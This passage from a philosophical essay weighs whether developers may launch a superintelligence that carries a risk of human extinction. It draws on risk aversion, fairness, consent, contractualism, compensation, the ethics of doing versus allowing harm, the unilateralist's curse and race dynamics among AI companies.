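If something could be worse than extinction, risk aversion might count in favor of pressing the button, not against it as people usually expect. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that efforts to secure a long, happy future also raise the chance of a long, miserable one. He argues that a sufficiently risk-averse person may therefore do better to promote extinction than to prevent it.

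For example, suppose a long future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, and extinction is worth 0. The average is 20, so ordinary expected utility favours survival. With r(p) = p², the long future is worth

−100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28

and extinction looks better. For the long future to be worth more than 0, its chance of being good would have to exceed about 71%. If the bad future were worth only −10, however, survival would again be better, at about 30.

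Many people would take the conclusion as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong, and Pettigrew himself examines ways to resist it. One version of the argument uses Buchak's default to conclude that we should be cautious on behalf of future people, because we don't know their attitudes and they might be cautious. Mogensen disputes this use of the default in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*.

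There are good reasons to doubt it. The man with the sore shoulder exists whichever treatment he gets, but if humanity went extinct, the people we are supposedly being cautious for would never exist. Extinction would also kill 8 billion people, most of whom presumably want to live, and leave no later generations who might have improved a future that was going badly.

Even so, Pettigrew identifies a real gap in the case against the button. We can't apply the advice to "be cautious" until we decide which outcome is worst. In the standard example the worst outcome is death, but some people would consider permanent servitude worse.

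### One shared risk or 8 billion separate ones

The button has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of killing nobody. Another technology might also give each of 8 billion people a 5% risk of death, but independently, like a drug with an occasionally fatal side effect. Its death toll would almost certainly be within 100,000 of 400 million. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

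If people care only about their own survival, neither they nor a planner who follows Harsanyi has a reason to prefer one technology to the other. Whether society should treat the two technologies differently depends partly on whether we judge them ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by the outcomes themselves.

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for sharing risks fairly conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. For example, a planner might be able either to expose one person to a 10% risk and another to none, or to expose both to independent 5% risks. The second option is fairer, but it is the only one that could harm both people.

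| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person faces 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Each faces 5% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

Sharing the risk lowers the chance of one death by half a percentage point and raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by a quarter point each. So a planner who prefers to share the risk, and who judges results only by the number of deaths, must also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. The same attitude applied to 8 billion people favours the button over the drug.

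Most people seem to feel the opposite. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a follow-up to Keeney's paper, compared the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population with a small independent risk to everyone. Most participants' answers showed aversion to catastrophes rather than a preference for sharing risks. The Dutch limits for nuclear accidents reflect the same aversion.

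A planner can avoid Keeney's conflict by caring about each person's chances as well as the number of deaths. The economist Peter Diamond made this point against Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose only one of two people, Ann and Bob, can have a prize. Harsanyi's planner sees no difference between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it, because one person wins either way. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. By the same reasoning, a technology that exposes everyone in the world to a 5% risk of death is fairer than one that is certain to kill all 400 million people in one region.

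But a choice that gives everyone the same chances can still lead to a bad result. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives an example about climate change that also applies to AI. Suppose everyone now has a well-being of 10, and a new technology will raise half the world to 19 and reduce the other half to 2, with a coin toss deciding which half gains. Each person's expected well-being rises to 10.5. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the world will be far more unequal, and many people would judge it worse.

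Fleurbaey proposes scoring each possible outcome by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averaging the scores. The evaluator chooses how strongly to penalise inequality. With a moderate penalty, based on square roots, the unequal world scores about 8.3, so the planner should reject the technology even though it improves everyone's prospects.

The same method favours the shared risk over the independent ones. If survival has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, the drug, which leaves 95% of people alive and 5% dead, scores 0.95², or about 0.90. The button creates no inequality, since everyone lives or everyone dies, so it scores 0.95. The planner would accept a shared risk of up to 9.75% before preferring the drug. Fleurbaey agrees with Keeney here, and thinks avoiding catastrophes for their own sake seems attractive only because we imagine later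 generations are also at risk.

In the button case, later generations are affected, because a failed launch leaves no survivors to have children. If the planner simply adds the value of humanity's continuation to these scores, the drug becomes better once that continuation is worth about 95% as much as the survival of everyone now alive. Fleurbaey's argument therefore supports treating a shared risk more leniently only if later generations get little weight. Otherwise, a shared 5% risk is much worse than 8 billion separate 5% risks.

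### The old, the ill and the poor

People who agree about the probability and dislike gambling equally may still want different launch dates because they expect to live for different lengths of time. Under Bostrom's timing formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person with 10 expected years left would do best to wait about four months, while a person with 60 years left would do best to wait almost 13 years.

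If the population were split equally between these two kinds of people and a planner maximized their total expected years, the best wait would be about four years. Counting the older people's years double would shorten it to a little over two years and raise everyone's risk of extinction at launch from about 32% to 39%.

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor favours an earlier launch, and he distinguishes two reasons for that priority. $100 may do a poor person more good than a rich one, and even if it did both equal good, the poor person might have a stronger claim to it. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

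The argument depends on how we decide who is badly off. The old have the strongest claim if we count the years people have left, and the young do if we count the years they have lived so far. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old just because he has lived fewer years, since both would have equally short lives without the medicine.

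The example supports comparing the total length of people's lives. Bostrom thinks that, by this measure, old people in rich countries are often worse off than young people, who can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. But he is comparing the lives people would have without the technology. A planner who instead gives priority to whoever ends up worst off will worry more about a 10-year-old who dies in a failed launch than about an 85-year-old who dies waiting for a safer one.

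Bostrom's case for a faster launch assumes that poor people would share in the longer and better lives it might bring, but he leaves aside how the gains would be divided between countries. If life-extending treatments reached only the rich for the first 30 years, many poor people would die before benefiting. They would face the same risk of extinction from the launch as everyone else, with much less to gain.

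## Imposing the risk on people who have not agreed

People who would share the danger of a launch but get little of the benefit have an obvious reason to object. People who would gain as much as anyone may also object, because nobody asked them. The person who launches may gladly take the risk herself, but her act is a risk imposition on everyone else, meaning it exposes them to a chance of harm they have not chosen.

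If everyone had a right not to be killed that ruled out every action that makes their death more likely, nobody could drive through a town, because each driver slightly raises the chance that someone there will die in an accident. The philosopher Hansson concludes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that such a strict right would make human society impossible.

If the right covered only risks above some probability, driving would be allowed, but the American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that believers in strong rights could justify any such limit. In their tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is unclear why some probabilities should be too small. Hansson thinks a small chance of a great harm may deserve different treatment from a small harm, but he agrees that the limit would have to come from outside the theory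 of rights.

If people had no right against having risks imposed on them, any gamble with a good average outcome would be permitted. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a factory and only one repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of death. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so a planner who only minimises expected deaths must send him in, whether he agrees or not. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to treat him that way.

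### A fair system of risks

In his own proposal, Hansson starts from a right not to face risks from other people, and asks when other considerations override it. Total benefits that exceed the total harms can't be enough, because that would justify sacrificing the repairman. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, strangers could not drive past your house, since their journeys do nothing for you.

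A general permission to drive is different, because it lets you drive too. People also exchange different kinds of risk. A factory near your home may endanger you to make goods you never use, while a distant factory endangers its neighbours to make goods you do use.

Such exchanges can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society, while a protected upper class gains a great deal. He therefore accepts exposing a person to a risk only if this is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

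Pressing the button passes a test that driving fails, because everyone it endangers would also receive the benefit. In the standard example, pressing it at a 5% risk raises each person's life expectancy from 40 years to 1,330. If only years matter, pressing it is to everyone's advantage even at a 90% risk, since each person would still gain 100 years on average. The test is therefore surprisingly permissive for a rule meant to protect individuals.

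The result depends on who decides what counts as an advantage. A woman who would accept at most a 3% risk, because she cares about humanity's continuation, is worse off by her own values if someone launches at 5%. Judging advantage by each person's own values therefore gives everyone a veto, as under a unanimity rule. If advantage is measured by life expectancy instead, the rule allows a planner to ignore her reason for objecting.

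Hansson's requirement of fairness is more useful. If life-extending treatments reached poor people 30 years late, a 5% risk would leave a poor person with about 650 expected years instead of 1,330. That is still far more than 40, so the system would work to their advantage, but they could reasonably demand a fairer share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that a fair system may have to make up for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A dying patient could use this to argue for an early launch.

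The button case also involves little exchange of risks. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree, and they follow common rules about licences, speed and insurance. A few AI companies could endanger 8 billion people who pose no comparable danger to them. Traffic seems fair in large part because people impose equal risks on each other, though Hansson's final rule doesn't strictly require this.

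### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also asks for a justification that each person could accept. It holds that an action is wrong if it cannot be justified by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that an objection must concern an individual's own well-being, claims or status, and that we compare objections one at a time without adding them up. So it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs.

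Contractualists disagree about how to apply their theory to risks. Johann Frick compares people's complaints ex ante, by their prospects before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which one million children will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.

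Frick favours the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. Doctors could truthfully tell each child that they had acted in that child's interest. A contractualist who compares complaints ex post, by how people end up, would choose the first, because about 1,000 children would die after receiving the second, and each would have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

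Rüger thinks Frick's view makes ignorance too important. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where the cracking glass would slightly disfigure each person. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

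If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage has only a one in 26 chance of being in the weak box. On Rüger's ten-point scale of well-being, shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the others. Frick's view therefore favours letting the person in the weak box die to spare 25 others a minor injury. Rüger finds it hard to believe that making the boxes opaque could make this right.

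Frick's objection is weaker in the button case because everyone lives or dies together, so the presser does not sacrifice an unknown person for the benefit of others. If everyone valued years equally, his view would therefore permit the launch at a 5% risk, and at any risk up to 97% if the only alternative were never to launch.

The choice between launching now and waiting is harder, because people's interests differ. Suppose developers can launch today at a 5% risk or in a year at a 1% risk. The table compares a woman who expects to live another 40 years with a man who expects to live another six months, assuming each has a constant risk of death.

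| Person | Expected years, launch today | Expected years, launch in a year | Loss under the worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with 40 years left | 1,330 | 1,353 | 23 |
| Man with six months left | 1,330 | 188 | 1,142 |

The man's complaint against waiting is about 50 times as strong as the woman's complaint against launching. If we can't add complaints together, his settles the choice in favor of launching even if everyone else is in her position, so one dying man's complaint could justify adding four percentage points to the whole world's risk of extinction.

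Frick considers a similar choice between rescuing a trapped miner named Jones and spending the same money on safety measures that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. On average, the safety measures would save two lives. Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else has as strong a claim. But he concedes that if there were enough other miners, we should let Jones die, and that we would then need to supplement contractualism with principles about the total loss of life.

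The same concession favours waiting in the button case. The extra four percentage points come to 320 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people would die during the year at today's rate. Rüger objects that if other principles are brought in whenever contractualism gives an unwelcome answer, the theory itself contributes little. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) similarly finds that many principles meant to replace adding up harms in effect still add them up.

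When Endörfer compares complaints ex post, a victim's complaint gets its full weight only if someone is almost certain to suffer the harm. This limits the extra protection that comparing complaints ex post might seem to give people. If a product gave each of 8 billion people an independent one in 100 million chance of death, about 80 people would die, and each would have a very strong complaint. Endörfer would forbid the product if it brought other people only modest benefits.

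A single launch with a 5% risk of extinction does not meet his condition, because it has a 95% chance of killing nobody. Supporters of the ex post view could therefore discount everyone's complaint by its improbability, as Frick does. The strange result is that a product almost certain to kill 80 people faces a stricter test than a launch with 400 million expected deaths.

The difference shrinks if we judge general permissions instead of single launches. Contractualists ask which principles people could reject, and a company that claims permission for one release will probably want permission for the next. If each release carried Häggström's illustrative 2% risk of extinction, the cumulative risk would pass 95% after about 150 releases. Endörfer's condition would then be met, and people could reject a principle that allowed companies to continue indefinitely.

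Another proposal, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount complaints only by objective risk, the chance that exists in the world, and not by uncertainty due to our ignorance. This would help Zeta, since the weak box already has a particular person in it. But a finished AI system may already be sound or fatally flawed before launch. Whether people had a full complaint would then depend on a fact the developers did not know, so the proposal would give them little guidance.

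All these versions also face the difficulty that contractualists count only personal reasons. A person's interest in staying alive clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that her wish for humanity to continue does. Contractualists may therefore have to leave out that wish, even though it is the main reason some people would accept less risk.

### Nobody left to compensate

Compensation often makes ordinary risks easier to justify. Endörfer borrows an example in which Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on him. Each person under the flight path faced a one-in-a-million risk, but ten million people lived there, so such an injury was practically certain.

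Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would make up for Jeb's injury. An airline could pay this to each person it injured, or it could pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and owe the victims nothing more. Both plans have the same expected value for each person. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he had already received his 50 cents.

Nozick defined full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. Endörfer notes that no payment can do this for someone who has died. After an ordinary fatal accident, a company can at least support the victim's family, and the prospect of large claims gives it a reason to be careful. Neither would hold for extinction, because the family, the courts and the company would all be gone.

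The longer life that a successful launch would bring is not compensation either. Jeb receives money because he has been harmed, whereas people in the button case would live longer only if nobody had been harmed.

The remaining option is to pay people in advance. At Jones's figure of about $10 million for an American life, each person would receive $500,000 for a 5% risk. Paying 8 billion people would take $4 quadrillion, dozens of times what the world produces in a year. For a one in a million risk, the payment would be $10 each, or $80 billion, which the largest technology companies might be able to pay. The $500,000 payment is probably too low, because the $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks.

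Payment would also not settle whether the act was permissible. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at another person's legs and pull the trigger once, provided they compensate the victim. People could reject this rule even if the compensation were perfect, because the rule disregards their control over their own lives. Sending people $10 they had not asked for would not show that they had agreed to the launch.

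### Asking 8 billion people

Doctors usually ask for a patient's consent before an operation. They explain the operation and its risks, and the patient can accept, refuse or change her mind. This works because her decision mainly affects her own body, and if she refuses, other patients can still have the operation.

Nobody could launch a potentially fatal superintelligence only for volunteers. If everyone has to consent, each person can veto the launch. Even if only one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people would veto it, and hundreds of millions of small children could not give informed consent. Hansson makes the same point about everyday life. If you could veto my driving and I could veto your coal fire, everyone would soon be blocking everyone else.

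A weaker requirement leaves some people exposed against their will. Häggström cites a 2006 paper in which Hansson argues that such an arrangement should not be called "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A fair vote may give a government good reason to act, but the people who voted against the launch have still not consented to it.

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent is a poor fit for projects that affect whole societies, but he doesn't think this frees AI companies to proceed as they like. In 2025 he called for collective democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk was a central issue. In 2026 he asked for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". He thought requiring everyone's agreement might be going too far.

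Häggström considers geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) to be perhaps the closest comparison in the literature, since it could also affect nearly everyone. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2015) distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, and asks how well each suits decisions about geoengineering.

Requiring everyone's explicit consent would again give each person a veto. Consent can also be implied by behaviour, as when a boxer enters the ring and so accepts being hit. But a person who uses a chatbot to write a letter has not accepted a risk of extinction, and billions of people have hardly any say in whether companies build more powerful systems. They also can't avoid the danger by refusing to use the product.

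Some philosophers think that a lack of consent should not always be decisive. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that other considerations can override the need for consent to solar geoengineering, given the worsening climate crisis and the slow response to it. Someone who believes that billions will die without superintelligence could make a similar argument. But overriding a refusal would seem to require an emergency that has no safer solution, and a pause for safety work is often a safer solution.

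### What people would agree to if they were rational

Hypothetical consent is the consent people would give if they were rational and well informed. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. They can't ask her, waiting might kill her, and nearly everyone in her position would want the operation.

Most of the people a launch would endanger are conscious and could be asked whether they agree. If a woman has heard the arguments and refused, it makes little sense to say that she would agree. A developer might reply that she is irrational, but we saw that a person can have a low limit on acceptable risk without making any mistake, for example because she cares about later generations.

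It is also unclear what rational people would agree to. Hansson notes that no single rule for choosing under risk has won general acceptance. People who follow maximin would refuse to launch however small the risk, while people who maximise their expected years of life would accept almost any risk if the alternative were never launching. If we assume that everyone follows the same rule, they will all agree, but then any justification for launching comes from the rule and not from their hypothetical consent.

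Nobody can ask small children or people not yet born whether they accept a risk. Hypothetical consent may be the best available substitute for a child's actual consent, as it is when parents choose a medical treatment. But if Buchak is right that we should be cautious for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, a developer has less freedom to impose risks on children than on adults who have agreed.

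### Can someone who would press complain?

Some of the people exposed to the risk would have pressed the button themselves. If one of them complains when somebody else presses it, the presser can reply, "You would have done the same." On this view, consistency requires anyone who would press the button to accept the risk when others impose it.

The reply conflates preferring an outcome, consenting to the act that brings it about, and authorising someone to make decisions for you. A woman might be delighted to sell her house for $500,000 and still have a complaint if a neighbour sold it at that price without asking her. Even if she agreed to the sale, that would not put the neighbour in charge of her savings.

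In the button example, a person who prefers the launch thinks the world would be better with it. If she consents, she gives up some of her objections to this particular launch. If she authorises a company to decide, she accepts that its decision counts for her, perhaps even when she disagrees with it. Aaronson's Faust parameter of up to 2% expresses a preference, so it would not by itself give OpenAI permission to expose even him to a 2% risk.

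Her complaint depends on how well the launch matches her own preferences. If it matches them exactly, she is no worse off in prospect, and she can complain only that someone made a decision about her life without asking her. That is a real complaint, like that of a patient whose surgeon performs an operation she wanted before she has agreed to it, but it is weaker than the complaint of a patient who refused the operation.

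A real launch will rarely match her preferences exactly. She might accept a 5% risk as a last resort, but not from a developer who could make the launch much safer by waiting a year. She may also have assumed that independent testers would estimate the risk or that poor countries would share in the benefits.

The demand for consistency applies most strongly to someone who would impose the risk without asking anyone. Suppose Amina says she would launch at a 2% risk without consulting Ben, then complains when Ben does so without consulting her. If the two launches are alike in every important way, she can't reasonably condemn his while accepting her own.

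But she can restore consistency either by withdrawing her complaint or by deciding that she should not have been willing to press without asking. Having someone else gamble with her life might give her a good reason to choose the second. A burglar whose own house is burgled learns what burglary is like for the victim, and his own crimes do not make the other burglar's act permissible.

Even if Amina had to withdraw her complaint, people who would refuse the risk could keep theirs. In the invented population from the discussion of group decisions, only a quarter of people, or 2 billion, accept a 5% risk. The consistency argument applies at most to them, and not to the other 6 billion, who were never willing to take the risk.

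Someone who presses the button might add that she is exposing others only to a danger she faces herself. That avoids one complaint we could make about a factory manager who stays safe outside while sending the repairman into the explosion. But people who face the same danger can have different amounts to lose. If an 85-year-old with two years left to live presses the button, she risks those two years and also the 70 that a child has left.

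### Deaths from refusing

Bostrom disputes the idea that refusing to build superintelligence leaves people alone. He answers the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds it by saying one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The people who die during a delay have not agreed to it, just as others have not agreed to the launch.

He is right that no option has everyone's consent. So a lack of consent can't by itself make launching wrong, or waiting would be wrong for the same reason. Critics of an early launch need some other difference between launching and waiting, and the most natural one is the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

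Many people think killing is harder to justify than letting someone die. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use her organs to save five dying patients, even though letting them die means more deaths. Similarly, a developer whose system killed everyone would have caused their deaths, while a developer who never built it would have let people die of old age or disease.

The developer wouldn't intend anyone's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one down without checking whether anybody is below. A reckless launch resembles the careless throw, which is less wicked than murder, but the thrower is still responsible in a way that a passer-by who fails to catch the brick is not.

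One way to apply the distinction is to count each year of life that the launch takes away k times as much as a year that it could add. Let G be the value that a person gains if the launch succeeds, and L the value that they lose if it fails. Pressing is then better when

(1 − p) × G > k × p × L

so the acceptable risk is G/(G + k × L). In the standard example, a person who values every year equally has a G of 1,360 years and an L of 40. If the value of extra years levels off, as in the earlier illustration, G is 0.37 and L is 0.63.

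| Weight on losses the launch causes (k) | Limit, every year equal | Limit, value levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 37% |
| 10 | 77% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.6% |

Someone who values each later century as much as the next few decades will accept a large risk even if causing a loss is 100 times as bad as failing to provide a gain. For someone who values the later centuries much less, a weight of ten instead of 100 is enough to rule out most of the risks that people have discussed. The distinction between causing a loss and failing to provide a gain therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't by itself refute Bostrom's argument, and nobody has a principled way to choose the weight.

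Some philosophers would refuse to weigh killing against the lives it saves, and would forbid it even when it saves many more people. If they extended this ban to every act that might kill someone, they would again have to forbid driving. They still need an account of which risks are acceptable, so the distinction between killing and failing to save can't replace the theories of fair systems and individual complaints.

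The comparison with the transplant is also imperfect, because the healthy visitor gets nothing from her death, whereas each person in the button case might be a victim or a beneficiary. In that respect, the launch is more like Bostrom's operation, which puts the patient at risk for her own good. But if a patient refuses an operation, the surgeon does not wrong her by letting her die. Another patient who wants the operation can have it, but he can't demand that the surgeon operate on everyone else in the ward.

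This gives the people who refuse an advantage over those who want an immediate launch. A dying man has a strong claim to help, but that doesn't usually give him a right to put unwilling people in mortal danger.

Ambulances show that the advantage has limits. They drive through red lights and sometimes kill pedestrians, yet most of us accept this. Endörfer discusses two reasons: any of us might need an ambulance one day, and the exemption saves more lives than it takes. He adds that the exemption should cover only emergencies, so an ambulance should not run a red light to deliver medicine for a cold.

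A company that releases a slightly better model to keep up with its rivals cannot justify the risk by citing an emergency. That justification would be much stronger for a superintelligence that could cure fatal diseases. Even then, there is a case for waiting if a short delay would greatly reduce the risk, just as an ambulance crew should take a far safer road if it is almost as fast.

People who want to ban the technology can't rely on the distinction between causing and allowing harm as easily as a developer who declines to build it. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns does more than allow a death. But if the lifeguard were about to steer his boat through a crowd of other swimmers, stopping him might be justified because it would protect them. A ban on a dangerous system can be defended in the same way while the system remains dangerous. If the system became safe enough,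 continuing the ban would only keep help from people who needed it.

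## Deciding who may press the button

If any one of several developers can launch a system alone, the launch may go ahead even when nearly everyone rightly opposes it. Nine of ten developers could study the evidence, conclude that the system is too dangerous and hold back, and the tenth could still launch it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem with a simple model. Every actor wants what is best for everyone, and each makes her own estimate of whether an action would do more good than harm. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

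1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly launching a harmful system, the chance that at least one of them launches it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer's estimate, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The table compares this with a majority vote among the same actors, again with a 10% chance of error each.

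| Number of actors | Harmful launch if any one can act | Harmful launch if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

These figures hold only if the actors make mistakes independently. AI developers use similar methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes. If all eleven relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all be wrong at once, and the chance of a harmful launch would be 10% with or without a vote.

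The curse does not require bad motives. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits before him, but only one person had to think it a good idea. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The actors in the model share the same values and differ only in their estimates. Developers may also differ in how much risk they will accept, which adds to the problem. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk of a launch is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Nine developers will launch only when it reaches 1%, which takes about 37 years. The tenth accepts a 30% risk and launches after about five. Everyone in the world then faces the risk that the boldest developer accepted, despite the caution of the other nine.

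### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become reluctant enough that the group no longer acts too often.

Sharing evidence before anyone acts is the most obvious way to achieve this, since people sometimes disagree because one knows something another doesn't. But rival companies have secrets to protect, some evidence is itself dangerous to spread, and people who have seen the same evidence can still disagree.

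An actor who can't consult the others can still correct her own estimate. Her decision matters only if everyone else has held back, and if they have, they probably saw something that worried them. In one of the paper's calculations, the typical error in an estimate is 1. Someone who alone can act should do so whenever she estimates the benefit to be above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1.

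*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* finds that such reasoning helps a good deal but works much less well than a majority vote. The essay applies a result from the study of juries to researchers who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. In one example, 15 researchers each have private evidence that is right 75% of the time, and the paper is as likely to be harmful as beneficial. If they all follow their own evidence and the paper is harmful, someone will publish it about 99% of the time. If they all allow for one another's silence, a researcher whose evidence favours publishing should do so only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then still comes out about 43% of the time, compared with less than 2% under a majority vote.

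People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest holding a vote, or at least imagining how one would go, or following existing laws that prevent people from acting alone. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards acting, because that person's errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

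Scientists have managed such restraint before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But they were a fairly small professional community, and none of them risked losing a trillion-dollar market by waiting.

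### When the group is wrong

Deferring to a group can also prevent good acts. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It mainly argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from social disapproval to prison, so a further rule against acting alone would mostly obstruct progress.

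The examples support a lone launch less than they support other kinds of dissent. Petrov's decision helped prevent an irreversible act, so his case favours letting one person refuse. Doctors could try handwashing and give it up if it failed. Tubman broke the law, but the people she led to freedom had agreed to go, and a vote of everyone affected by slavery would have looked very different from a vote of slaveholders.

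Giving every member of a group a veto creates the opposite problem. In one of the paper's examples, from Norse mythology, the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. If ten governments must all approve a safe and valuable system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%.

The two mistakes are equally likely in these examples, but they are seldom equally bad. A mistaken launch could end humanity, while a mistaken refusal can usually be reversed later, although people the technology might have saved will die in the meantime. This is a reason to make approval harder than refusal without giving everyone a veto. If seven of the ten governments had to approve, and their errors were independent, they would approve about one in 110,000 harmful systems and block about 1.3% of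 good ones.

Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that existing institutions often already prevent the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because others can stop it during the years of trials that follow. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since a bad product usually fails without much harm to others.

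Armstrong thinks people should worry about the curse when a disaster is unlikely but extreme, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is new. He thought future AI would meet all three conditions. The malaria researcher can be optimistic because other people will check her work before it reaches patients. A developer whose system might kill everyone can rely on such a check only if one exists before the launch.

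### "If I don't press, someone else will"

A developer might accept all this and still think refusing is pointless because a rival will launch anyway. Elon Musk warned for years about the dangers of AI before founding an AI company. In June 2025 he said he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

How much this lowers the harm you add depends on what your rival would do. Let p be the risk of extinction from your launch, s the chance that the rival launches if you don't, and p′ the risk from the rival's launch. If your launch would take the place of your rival's, the risk you add is

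p − s × p′

The table shows the results when your own launch carries a 5% risk.

| Chance the rival launches | Risk of the rival's launch | Risk you add | Expected deaths you add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 5 points | 400 million |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5 points | 200 million |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5 points | 40 million |
| 90% | 1% | 4.1 points | 328 million |
| 90% | 10% | −4 points | −320 million |

In the last row, you save lives by launching first, because your rival is almost certain to launch and is twice as dangerous. A developer who honestly believes this has a serious moral argument. But the fourth row shows how easily that argument fails. If the rival is likely to launch later, after more safety work, going first prevents a safer launch.

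The formula also assumes that only one of you will launch. That might be true if the first superintelligence made all others unnecessary or could stop them. With ordinary AI models, one company's release doesn't keep another's off the market. If your rival is certain to launch and each launch carries an independent 5% risk, launching as well raises the total risk from 5% to 9.75%. That adds 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the 5 you would add if you had no rival.

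Estimates of s, the chance that the rival launches, can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose ten developers would all rather wait, but each expects the other nine to launch. Each can truthfully say that refusing alone would change little, so all ten launch. Their predictions are correct only because everyone acts on the same excuse. If ten men shoot a prisoner at the same moment and any one of the bullets would have killed him, it would be absurd to conclude that nobody is to blame for his death.

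In that situation, the argument supports looking for an agreement before launching. Someone who makes the argument sincerely should be willing to stop if the others stop, say so publicly, and accept inspections that would let rivals check that they have stopped. They should also consider whether their launch makes others hurry, since a company that joins a race because it seems inevitable makes it harder for everyone else to leave.

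Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply a similar test in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. Some American developers say that if they don't build superintelligence, China will, and that this would be even worse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone who thought both outcomes horrible would at least raise the possibility of a treaty. They add that OpenAI's founders gave other reasons for starting the company.

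### What the presser stands to gain

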